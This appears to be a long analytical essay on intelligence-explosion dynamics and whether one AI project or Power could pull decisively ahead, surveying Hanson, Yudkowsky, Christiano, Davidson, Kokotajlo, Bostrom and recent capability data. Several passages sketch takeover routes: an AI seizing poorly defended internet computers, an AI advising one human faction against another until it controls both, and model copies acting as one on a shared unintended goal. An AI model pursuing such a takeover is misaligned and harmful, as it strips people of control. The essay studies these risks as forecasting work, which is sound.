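### Hanson, More and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky illustrated the case where r is 2 in an early essay on the Singularity. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, until computers as capable as those researchers take over the work. The first doubling still takes two years, but the computers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take a total of four years.

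The economist Robin Hanson criticized this argument in September 1998, during a discussion of Vinge's essay that he had organized on the Extropians list. He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without any matching change in how fast computers improved. He added that no one would expect the doubling time to halve if twice as many people worked on computers next year. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to predict anything. But he maintained that once AIs can influence the speed of progress, the history of human progress stops being a guide, and positive feedback tends to push things to extremes. He thought the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first AI with transhuman scientific ability.

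Hanson's broader complaint was that people imagined an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 percent smarter, and assumed without noticing that the task stays equally hard each time. In practice, people do the easiest things first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades, but chips had not improved any faster, because designing them had also become harder.

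Max More doubted that superintelligence would transform the world suddenly, mainly because the rest of the world would slow it down. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies working at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before the benefit showed up in productivity figures. More allowed that superintelligence might appear suddenly, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with its effects spreading gradually.

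Ten years later Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the matter at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about every 900 years when most people farmed and about every 15 years after industry took over. He thought another such transition might bring an economy that doubles in weeks, but he denied that this growth would happen inside one project. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, each of little use without the others, which spread through trade, copying and people changing jobs. A team with one brilliant insight about intelligence would still need thousands of other people's improvements.

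This supports stepwise growth, and it may support Brown's hope for many Powers. But it doesn't suggest that the growth would be manageable, because an economy that doubles every few weeks would give human institutions almost no time to respond.

Yudkowsky repeated that human history is a poor guide to minds that can rewrite themselves. He also pointed to evolution, which made the human brain only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's, on much the same plan, yet enormously more capable. Hanson's explanation suited his own view. He credited language, which let people share innovations quickly and build on one another's work. If so, the leap in human ability came from many minds pooling small improvements, and better individual brains were only part of the cause.

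Yudkowsky's best illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The physicists withdrew the control rods a little at a time. As long as each fission caused, on average, fewer than one further fission, the reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction began to double every two minutes. The physicists had changed the reactor gradually, but it behaved quite differently once the average passed one.

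He also concluded from this that steady progress at a human pace would take a remarkable coincidence, with diminishing returns almost exactly cancelling the feedback. Going by the table, this seems too strong. Ten doublings take ten years when r is 1 and nearly six when r is 1.2, and many people would describe both as "a few years". During a thousandfold increase, r can differ from 1 by a fair margin without growth fizzling out or exploding overnight. The coincidence is needed only if growth has to stay steady over a much longer range.

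In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about returns on investment, namely how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve that thinking. He drew evidence from the fossil record, which shows that our ancestors' brains grew several times larger over a few million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept adding it if each addition had brought much less benefit than the last. He also drew on the computer industry, where engineers had improved chips exponentially while their own brains stayed the same. He argued that engineers running on the chips they designed should therefore improve them faster than exponentially. He admitted that such evidence fits many different curves, and he called for formal models that could rule some of them out.

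### Are good ideas getting too hard to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly good evidence. He gave four reasons to expect the growth to slow: ideas become harder to find, some stage of the process becomes a bottleneck, physical resources run out, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

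His evidence on ideas came from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chips improving at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that each researcher was achieving far less, and that Yudkowsky was wrong to treat the industry's progress as the product of constant effort.

But the same figures can support Yudkowsky. The 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors. If the chips themselves had done the research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, the effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty. An explosion depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers get better,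 and Bloom's figures do not show that they do.

The bottleneck objection has held up better. Suppose an AI does 90 percent of a research project instantly and people must do the rest. The project goes at most ten times faster, however capable the AI becomes. For the project to go a hundred times faster, the AI would have to do 99 percent of the work.

Thorstad's point about modest gains depends on how one measures performance. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. Each doubling of computing power has tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so the same progress looks linear in rating points, which seems a poor return, and exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how quickly a better player could design a better chess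 program.

Thorstad was right that Good and many later writers had assumed strong feedback without demonstrating it, but he did not show that the feedback is weak. After 2022, the debate focused increasingly on measuring how strong the feedback is.

### Takeoff as a quantity

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to define "slow takeoff" precisely. Under his definition, a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At the economy's usual growth of about 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year.

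Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to transform the economy. He therefore thought a slow takeoff would mean more change sooner. Critics again cited chimpanzees as a case in which slightly worse intelligence was useless. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected for the ability to produce technology, whereas AI companies are always looking for anything that sells.

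Under his definition, growth counts as "slow" if there is a warning before the most extreme growth, however soon that growth follows. The world could go from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling within a few years, which would be faster than anything in economic history.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate how long takeoff would last. He measured takeoff from the point when AI could perform 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy to the point when it could perform all of them. Progress in the model depended on "effective compute", the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the programs that use it. His best guess was that going from 20 to 100 percent would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute. Progress would speed up along the way because companies would invest more as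 AI became more valuable, and AI would take over more of the research that improved chips and programs. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years, a 25 percent chance that it would last less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would last more than ten.

In Davidson's model, AI took over tasks one after another, without a sudden leap, but the process still ended within a few years in most runs. Christiano and Davidson both described growth that happens in steps but is not slow by the standards of governments.

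### Can better software feed on itself?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) separates the feedback into three loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help build more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it doesn't need new factories, machinery or raw materials, as chip production does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on the software loop for the same reason. It holds the stock of chips roughly constant, although AI already helps design chips and could speed up their production through robotics.

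To estimate whether the software loop would accelerate, Forethought's researchers asked how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If the number is above 1 and AI does all the research, each round of improvement arrives sooner than the last. This number is calculated differently from r in the growth equation, but for both, 1 is the threshold between slowing and accelerating. Forethought's central estimate in 2025 was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

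A range that wide includes both a fizzle and an explosion. Forethought used it in a simulation and gave a roughly 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. The result also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. To estimate this for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one researcher interviewed various people about how far efficiency could rise above the brain's. He conceded in the comments on the paper that his simulation had made this figure look much more certain than it is. A wider range for the figure would put more weight on "really dramatic intelligence explosions".

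The strongest objection is that AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research uses chips and labor in equal measure. If the elasticity is 2, a hundred times as much labor produces about thirty times as much research. If it is one half, even unlimited labor can only double the output. If it is zero, extra labor adds nothing.

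*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between chips and labor at leading AI companies. In the baseline model, the two replace each other easily, so a software explosion could go ahead. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is near zero, and progress needs proportionally more chips. The data on research computing and wages were too limited to settle which model is right. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Many ideas that help a small model also help a large one, but some fail at full scale, and it is expensive to find out which ones.

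A shortage of chips can slow AI progress at more than one point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two ways that better algorithms lead to further improvements. They affect the next improvement directly, and they also make AI more capable, which then helps with the research. The second effect weakens if there is too little human labor for tasks that AI cannot do, or too few chips to run experiments, run the AI researchers or train new models. A shortage of data would also limit the gain in capability, and relieving one shortage may only mean that another becomes the limit.

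*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how two kinds of AI improvement affect the speed of research. Research in the model consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and people must still do some of them. Gains in efficiency give a company more AI work from the same chips, while gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency alone soon stops helping because the human tasks limit the overall speed. If people must do 10 percent of the work on a project, for example, AI can make it at most ten times faster. Gains in capability keep raising that limit. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so the feedback from better AI to faster AI research could be weaker in practice.

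Training also takes time, which AI researchers cannot shorten just by thinking faster. Suppose each generation of AI takes at least three months to train and is twice as capable as the last. Capability could then double at most four times a year. The bottlenecks make Yudkowsky's hour implausible, and in this example they rule out an explosion within days, but they still allow a sixteenfold increase every year.

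### What has happened since 2020

The longest record of what AI can do on its own comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR gives them software tasks, measures how long human experts need for each, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In its 2025 study, that length was about nine seconds for GPT-3 (2020), about five minutes for GPT-4 (2023), and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). It doubled roughly every seven months, and the gain was spread over many models from several companies, with no single model accounting for most of it.

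More recent figures also show a steady rise, which may have sped up slightly. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The index rose by 20 points in the first fourteen months and by 24 in the next fifteen. One record above the trend is weak evidence of acceleration, and points on the index have no fixed relation to the ability to do AI research.

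The supply of computing power has also grown quickly, though its growth has slowed. According to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Newer chips can run more agents for the same amount of arithmetic.

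If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, that limit is rising two- or threefold a year. This growth also makes it hard to tell whether AI has begun to improve itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* discusses a definition of self-sustaining acceleration that requires progress to speed up "without any growth in exogenous inputs", such as human labor and training compute. Those inputs have grown enormously since 2020, and steady exponential progress from exponentially growing inputs is compatible with an r well below 1.

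Nobody has a good single measure of how much AI research is automated. Coding is the clearest case. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more of the work of building its successor. But heavy use does not prove that research goes faster. In a controlled trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work.

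Open-ended research has proved harder to automate than coding. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks with results that are easy to check, and that AI has improved rapidly on these. When leading AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results. Kapoor and his coauthors see a growing gap between the two kinds of work. If humans still have to choose good questions and judge unclear results, those tasks will limit the whole research process, however easy coding becomes. But the researchers plan to repeat the test with better models, and a single failure is little evidence of how long that limit will last.

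Forecasts of the pace differ. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that such forecasts have gained traction among AI researchers, but also cites critics such as François Chollet, who expects diminishing returns to prevent a rapid runaway. Stewart reports an Epoch estimate that as many as two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. They would be an enormous research workforce if they could do research, but agents running on cheap models are the least likely to be capable of it.

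The record since 2020 supports stepwise growth quite strongly. Many separate improvements have contributed, and no weak system has become all-powerful overnight. But growth has been very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, with the length of tasks AI can do rising from nine seconds to an hour in under five years. The record also can't rule out a threshold like the one in Fermi's reactor, since progress might look much the same either way until AI took over the last human tasks.

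### Human and organizational limits

Kapoor and his colleagues accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organizations. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

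This is a more developed version of More's argument from 1998. Hanson made a similar point on the list that September, when Hal Finney, another member, worried that laboratories would produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this had long been true of economic growth, and that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice.

But slow institutions affect Brown's argument in two ways, because they delay both the harm that AI can do through the ordinary economy and the response to it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that AI may speed up its own development relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. By that measure, slower institutions make the same rate of AI progress harder to manage.

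Software security already provides a small example. In a test that Bogaart and her coauthors describe, an AI model that anyone can download worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The flaws could still be exploited only because distributing a repair takes time, and an attacker with AI can now use that time cheaply.

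Kapoor and his coauthors do not think the bottlenecks are permanent or protect society enough. They want faster and better drug testing, reformed institutions, and more investment in society's ability to withstand harm, which they call the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Their case is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, where a new tool has to suit many people and rules. A company that builds AI can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. Organizational limits may therefore slow AI's effects on the rest of society much more than they slow the feedback loop that could produce the first Power.

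## Would gradual growth keep any one Power from pulling ahead?

Gradual growth might not keep one Power from pulling ahead, although Brown concluded directly from it that no individual would ever be invincible. Small steps seem likely to keep everyone close together, but a lead that is short in time can still be large in capability if the leader is growing fast. Whether the lead lasts depends on how much of the leader's progress the others share.

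### What a lead is worth

Suppose two rivals follow the same growth curve, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every nine months, the leader is 2^(3/9), or 1.26, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes it 2^3, or 8, times as capable. Growth is equally smooth in both cases.

The leader stays ahead by the same ratio if both rivals grow exponentially at the same rate. If the follower completes nine doublings while the leader completes ten, that ratio doubles.

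The follower does worse if each gain speeds up the next. The exponent r in the growth equation discussed earlier measures how strong this effect is. If r = 2, then dx/dt = x², and the solution is x = 1/(1/x₀ − t), where x₀ is the starting level, here 1 for the leader and 0.9 for the follower.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 times |
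| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 times |

The follower is on the same curve as the leader, 0.11 units of time behind. If a unit is a year, the follower reaches each level about forty days after the leader. Judged only by the dates, the race looks close throughout.

If r is below 1, the leader's percentage advantage shrinks instead. With r = 1/2 and the same starting points, the follower has reached 35.4 by the time the leader reaches 36, so an 11 percent advantage has fallen to less than 2 percent. Brown's step therefore holds for one kind of gradual growth but not for another, and the two kinds look much alike at first.

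A large advantage over each rival does not end parity, since the rivals may be stronger together. In the table, three followers would outmatch the leader at time 0.9, but it would take thirteen at time 0.99. These counts assume that the followers act together and that their capabilities add up. Brown himself had argued that the resources needed to beat a smarter opponent grow exponentially with the gap.

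A ceiling on intelligence would also help the followers. If the leader reaches a physical limit, the others reach it forty days later and catch up, unless the leader has used those forty days to stop them. Sandberg's observation that somebody else is usually close behind is therefore little reassurance if the race is fast enough.

### Den Otter's pact

Den Otter did not expect parity to arise by itself. He thought uploading would never become a mass technology. One or a few laboratories would build expensive prototypes, and the Singularity would follow quickly. Whoever used a prototype first would have everyone else at their mercy.

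Michael Lorrey, another list member, pointed out that somebody has to be first, and that nobody would ever upload if everyone guarded against even one Power getting there before them. He suggested questioning the candidates with lie detectors and having them swear an oath of office. Den Otter replied in March 1999 that this would catch only bad liars. He added that even the kindest person might turn into a murderous Power, and that he would not bet his life against it.

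He proposed a "Singularity group" instead. Its members would pool their money and brainpower, then all transcend at the same moment so that each had an equal chance. He admitted he had no idea what would happen next. In November den Otter explained that he opposed a head start for anyone, and he called "synchronized ascension of the project team" the obvious solution, since nobody was likely to become a Power alone.

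Brown imagined a whole society advancing together, whereas den Otter wanted the pact to secure parity only among the people who signed it, and expected that most others would "never know what hit them", as den Otter put it a year later.

Yudkowsky thought that even the signatories could not stay equally powerful. Dan Clemmensen made an early version of this objection on the list in May 1998. He argued that the first superintelligence would probably be one person working with a computer, and that it could improve the computer half so fast that there was no reason to expect a second before the first had taken over the world.

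In March 2000 Yudkowsky made the point more generally, writing that upgrading is "an inherently runaway process, and therefore inherently unsynchronized". Each improvement helps with the next, so any small difference between two members grows. The members would differ from the start, because their brains differ and they would choose different improvements. Whoever pulled ahead would also see the danger of letting someone else pull ahead, and would act on it.

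He called the result the "Highlander Scenario", after the 1986 film in which immortal swordsmen fight until one remains. He regarded it as the default because it needs only one break in the balance of power, at any point during the minds' growth. One member could improve too fast for the others to catch up, or attack could become stronger than defense, allowing somebody to strike first. He thought both were likely at every point.

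If only one member of a group of a thousand survives, and nothing marks out the winner in advance, each member, including den Otter, has a 0.1 percent chance. Den Otter conceded that this was true if there could be only one winner, but he answered that 0.1 percent control was still better than none, and that the real group would be much smaller. Yudkowsky replied that a smaller group was less likely to obtain the necessary nanotechnology.

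Even a small risk at each stage of growth adds up over many stages. Suppose there are twenty stages between an ordinary upload and a full Power, with a 5 percent chance at each that one mind pulls ahead of the rest. If the stages are independent, the probability of parity lasting through all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so a single winner is the more likely outcome.

But the stages probably aren't independent. Whether attack beats defense may depend on a few facts about physics and computing that hold at every stage. Suppose these facts are equally likely to make a break impossible or to make it 10 percent likely at each stage. The average risk per stage is still 5 percent, but parity has a 56 percent chance of lasting. Dependence can also make parity less likely to last, because a member who gains a slight lead at one stage enters the next with an advantage, which may raise the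 risk. If the risk starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point per stage, parity has only a 4 percent chance of lasting.

Den Otter's plan needs the gaps between Powers to stay small enough that the others could stop any one of them by combining. Yudkowsky also set the standard too high when he asked how the group could maintain "perfect synchronization", which is harder. A thousand Powers could tolerate one several times as capable as the others if they were willing to combine against it. They could also agree to wait for stragglers and inspect one another's hardware. The plan would still require members who trust nobody to let one another look inside their minds.

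### What narrows a lead and what widens it

In November 2008 Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. He used makers of lawnmowers and cell phones as examples, but his main question was whether the next great innovation would have a single winner. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the list with Yudkowsky's additions.

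Several items on the list narrow the gap. Competitors learn about one another's work through leaks, and can use what they learn better if they share standards and design features. Companies that buy parts from each other also share in each other's gains. And with more competitors, the best tends to have a smaller lead over the second best.

Other factors widen the gap between competitors. Each win may bring resources that help with the next. The first to arrive may be able to seize something valuable that is easy to defend. A competitor may also jump ahead by getting a few crucial choices right, if the product depends on those rather than on thousands of small ones.

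Hanson thought the historical trend was hopeful. One form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated video conferencing, hypertext and shared editing to a thousand computer professionals. Although he understood what was coming long before almost anyone else, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without having become radically productive. Hanson took this as evidence for his view that a few brilliant insights are not enough to pull ahead. Yudkowsky answered that the feedback was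 too weak, because better tools did not give the team better brains, whereas an AI's output can go directly into improving the AI.

In a later chapter, "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that new technologies start out with many different designs and then settle on common standards. Once AI had such standards, he expected developers to be able to exchange improvements, and a system built to share would outcompete one that relied only on its own. Yudkowsky doubted that minds of different designs could easily exchange what they had learned. So far Hanson has mostly been right. Today's leading language models use the same basic architecture, developers copy one another's methods within months, and a company can train its model on a rival model's answers.

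The developers also share suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to an AI News article on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. This keeps the developers close together, since none of them has a private source of much better chips. But a government or company that controlled the supply could quickly pull ahead by cutting off everyone else.

Trade also narrows the lead. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, points out that a developer may keep its methods secret and still profit most by renting out its AI. Rivals with money can then use the leader's best AI to build their own. Their research is also easier, because they know which kind of thing works, while the leader has to search among ideas that may all fail.

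The danger comes when the leader stops renting out its AI. Hoffman describes a project that has been maximizing its income and then switches all of its AI to improving itself. If most of its progress depends on knowledge nobody can buy, it might pull away before the others react. Stronger AI makes the switch more tempting, since the developer can't use computing time for research while it is serving customers.

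Computing power is also harder to share than ideas, because two companies can't use the same chip at the same time. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. Legal ownership can also keep rivals from using computers. The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, so a new method may be far more useful to an American developer than to a foreign one who learns of it the same day.

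A leader might pull ahead even without AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces data that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found two patterns. In one, imitation and the slow pace of investment let the follower catch up. In the other, the feedback is strong enough to turn a modest lead into extreme dominance.

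In the simulations, acting early helped the follower much more than acting after the gap had opened, and little worked against an intelligence explosion once it had started. Sytsma's results show that a lead can compound under a broad range of assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that nobody loses control of it. The finding is still awkward for Brown, because one side can end up too far ahead to catch through ordinary economic growth, without a seed AI.

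### Can a slow takeoff produce a decisive advantage?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one side take over the world. A side with this advantage might not use it, but according to Katja Grace's reading guide to the book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely to use it than a human group would.

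Bostrom compared how long the takeoff to superintelligence might last with the typical gap between competing projects. In past technology races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably complete it before anyone else begins theirs. If it lasts decades, several projects will be under way at once. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible. Bostrom added that a second project might start its takeoff before the first had finished and still be far inferior at the critical moment, as happens to the follower under dx/dt = x².

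Christiano disagreed in a reply that Grace published alongside the summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread because they are worth more when more people use them, so their owners sell them. A small group with a secret, in his view, will do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the secret is enormously valuable. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else.

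That number depends on the size of the team. For a company that spends $100 billion a year, a hundredfold gain would have the same effect. According to *The Epoch Brief*, the biggest technology companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, so the gain they would need has been falling. But a hundredfold gain over all competitors would still be extraordinary.

Christiano had said that the arrival of AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this picture and argued that a single project could still gain a decisive advantage. He put the chance of that happening in such a world at 30 percent or more.

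Kokotajlo began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been favored about ten to one against the entire world of 1910. So in the industrial era, a country thirty years ahead of all others could probably have conquered them. If everything goes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it goes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

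In Kokotajlo's model, a project can get such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas, makes the fastest progress and adds secrets faster than its rivals. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a company would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for a much shorter time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans.

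His example is less convincing than the model. He imagined that the leading companies "go quiet" and that the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months partway through. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the old pace they equal only 5 to 50. A six-month lead would meet his own thirty-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

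Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field finds 100 ideas a year, and a company starts the takeoff three years ahead, with 300 secret ideas. When the field speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas amount to less than four months of progress. To stay three years ahead, the company must collect 3,000 secret ideas, which would have been a thirty-year lead before the speedup.

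He compared the rivals to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car always passes each point three seconds later. Projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries behave this way, as do the two rivals in the table above. If 90 percent of the leader's progress instead comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds becomes much smaller.

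This correction is the best support so far for Brown's step. If most progress is public, speeding everything up shortens the time gap between rivals, and their capabilities stay fairly close. Kokotajlo accepted that the correction pointed to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, but he still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably get a decisive advantage. He also suspected that spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier races.

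A Power may not need an overall lead to dominate, either. One reader of the review suggested that a project could have a "tall" advantage, an overwhelming lead in one important capability, while its rivals kept up in everything else. For example, an AI that could break into any computer might not need to be better at anything else. Parity therefore requires the Powers to stay close in every capability that could win a war on its own.

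Kokotajlo argued that coalitions would find it hard to share AI research, which depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. History suggests that the weaker parties may not even form a coalition. In the discussion below Grace's summary, Joshua Fox cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that disease contributed greatly to the conquests and that many local rebels joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could win in the same way, by advising one human faction against another until it was in charge of both. If a Power can divide its rivals, it needs a much smaller lead than if it has to fight them all.

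### How far apart are the developers now?

By public measures, the leading developers are close together. In late May 2026, the top-scoring models from several of them had the following scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
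| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 |

Four points separated the American companies, a little under three months of progress at the index's recent rate of growth. The uncertainty in the scores is larger than that gap, and the ranges for all four companies overlap, so it was not clear who was ahead. Globaia, a group that makes scientific visualizations, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the top score passed from one developer to another, or about once every four months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes performance at the frontier as converging.

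Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025 the gap was about three months. China's gap has been larger over the long run. Epoch found that every record-setting model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Kimi K2.6 is Chinese and open, so by the spring of 2026 China was probably near the low end of that range.

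These figures are less exact than they look. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, developers release models in steps. Two models also rarely have the same score, so the gap depends on which releases one compares. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score five months earlier. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record by almost two points, which put Moonshot further behind in points but still five months behind in time.

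More importantly, the index covers only models that outsiders can test. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) warns that closed developers do not always release their best models, so the true gap is probably larger. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

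If they did, the two companies might stay level with each other while everyone else fell behind. Rivals could no longer rent the best AI, train on its answers or learn from its release what was possible. Less of the leaders' progress would be public, so rivals would have less help catching up. The companies' reasons concern safety, but the effect on parity would be much the same as in Kokotajlo's scenario where the leaders stop sharing their progress.

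The gaps are small at the present pace. If capability doubles every nine months, a four-month gap makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival and a seven-month gap 1.7 times, which is not enough to conquer the world. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, the same gaps would make the leader 16 and 128 times as capable. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes this point about the United States and China. It argues that the outcome depends on the difference in capability, so reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not be decisive in itself, but a small lead could grow rapidly once one side had automated AI research.

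On this evidence, Brown was right about the competition so far. Growth has been gradual, and no developer has stayed far ahead for long. But during that time, people did most of the research and developers released most of what they built. This step of his argument holds only if growth stays slow enough and progress remains shared, and secrecy at the leading companies is already reducing that sharing.

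### Many agents, few owners

A world with many AI agents could still have few Powers. If a company ran a million copies of one model, all working on the company's instructions, they would be a single party to any conflict. Hoffman counts agents as one if they have the same goals, because they have no reason to compete.

Separate ownership can have the opposite effect. Grace notes that the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than all of humanity without the AI having any strategic advantage, because different people control the copies and use them for different ends, as normally happens with a new technology. A model rented by ten thousand customers would then spread power among them.

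But if the developer can retrain those copies or switch them off, the customers are independent only as long as the developer allows it. And if training has given every copy the same unintended goal, the copies may act as one party no matter who is paying for them.

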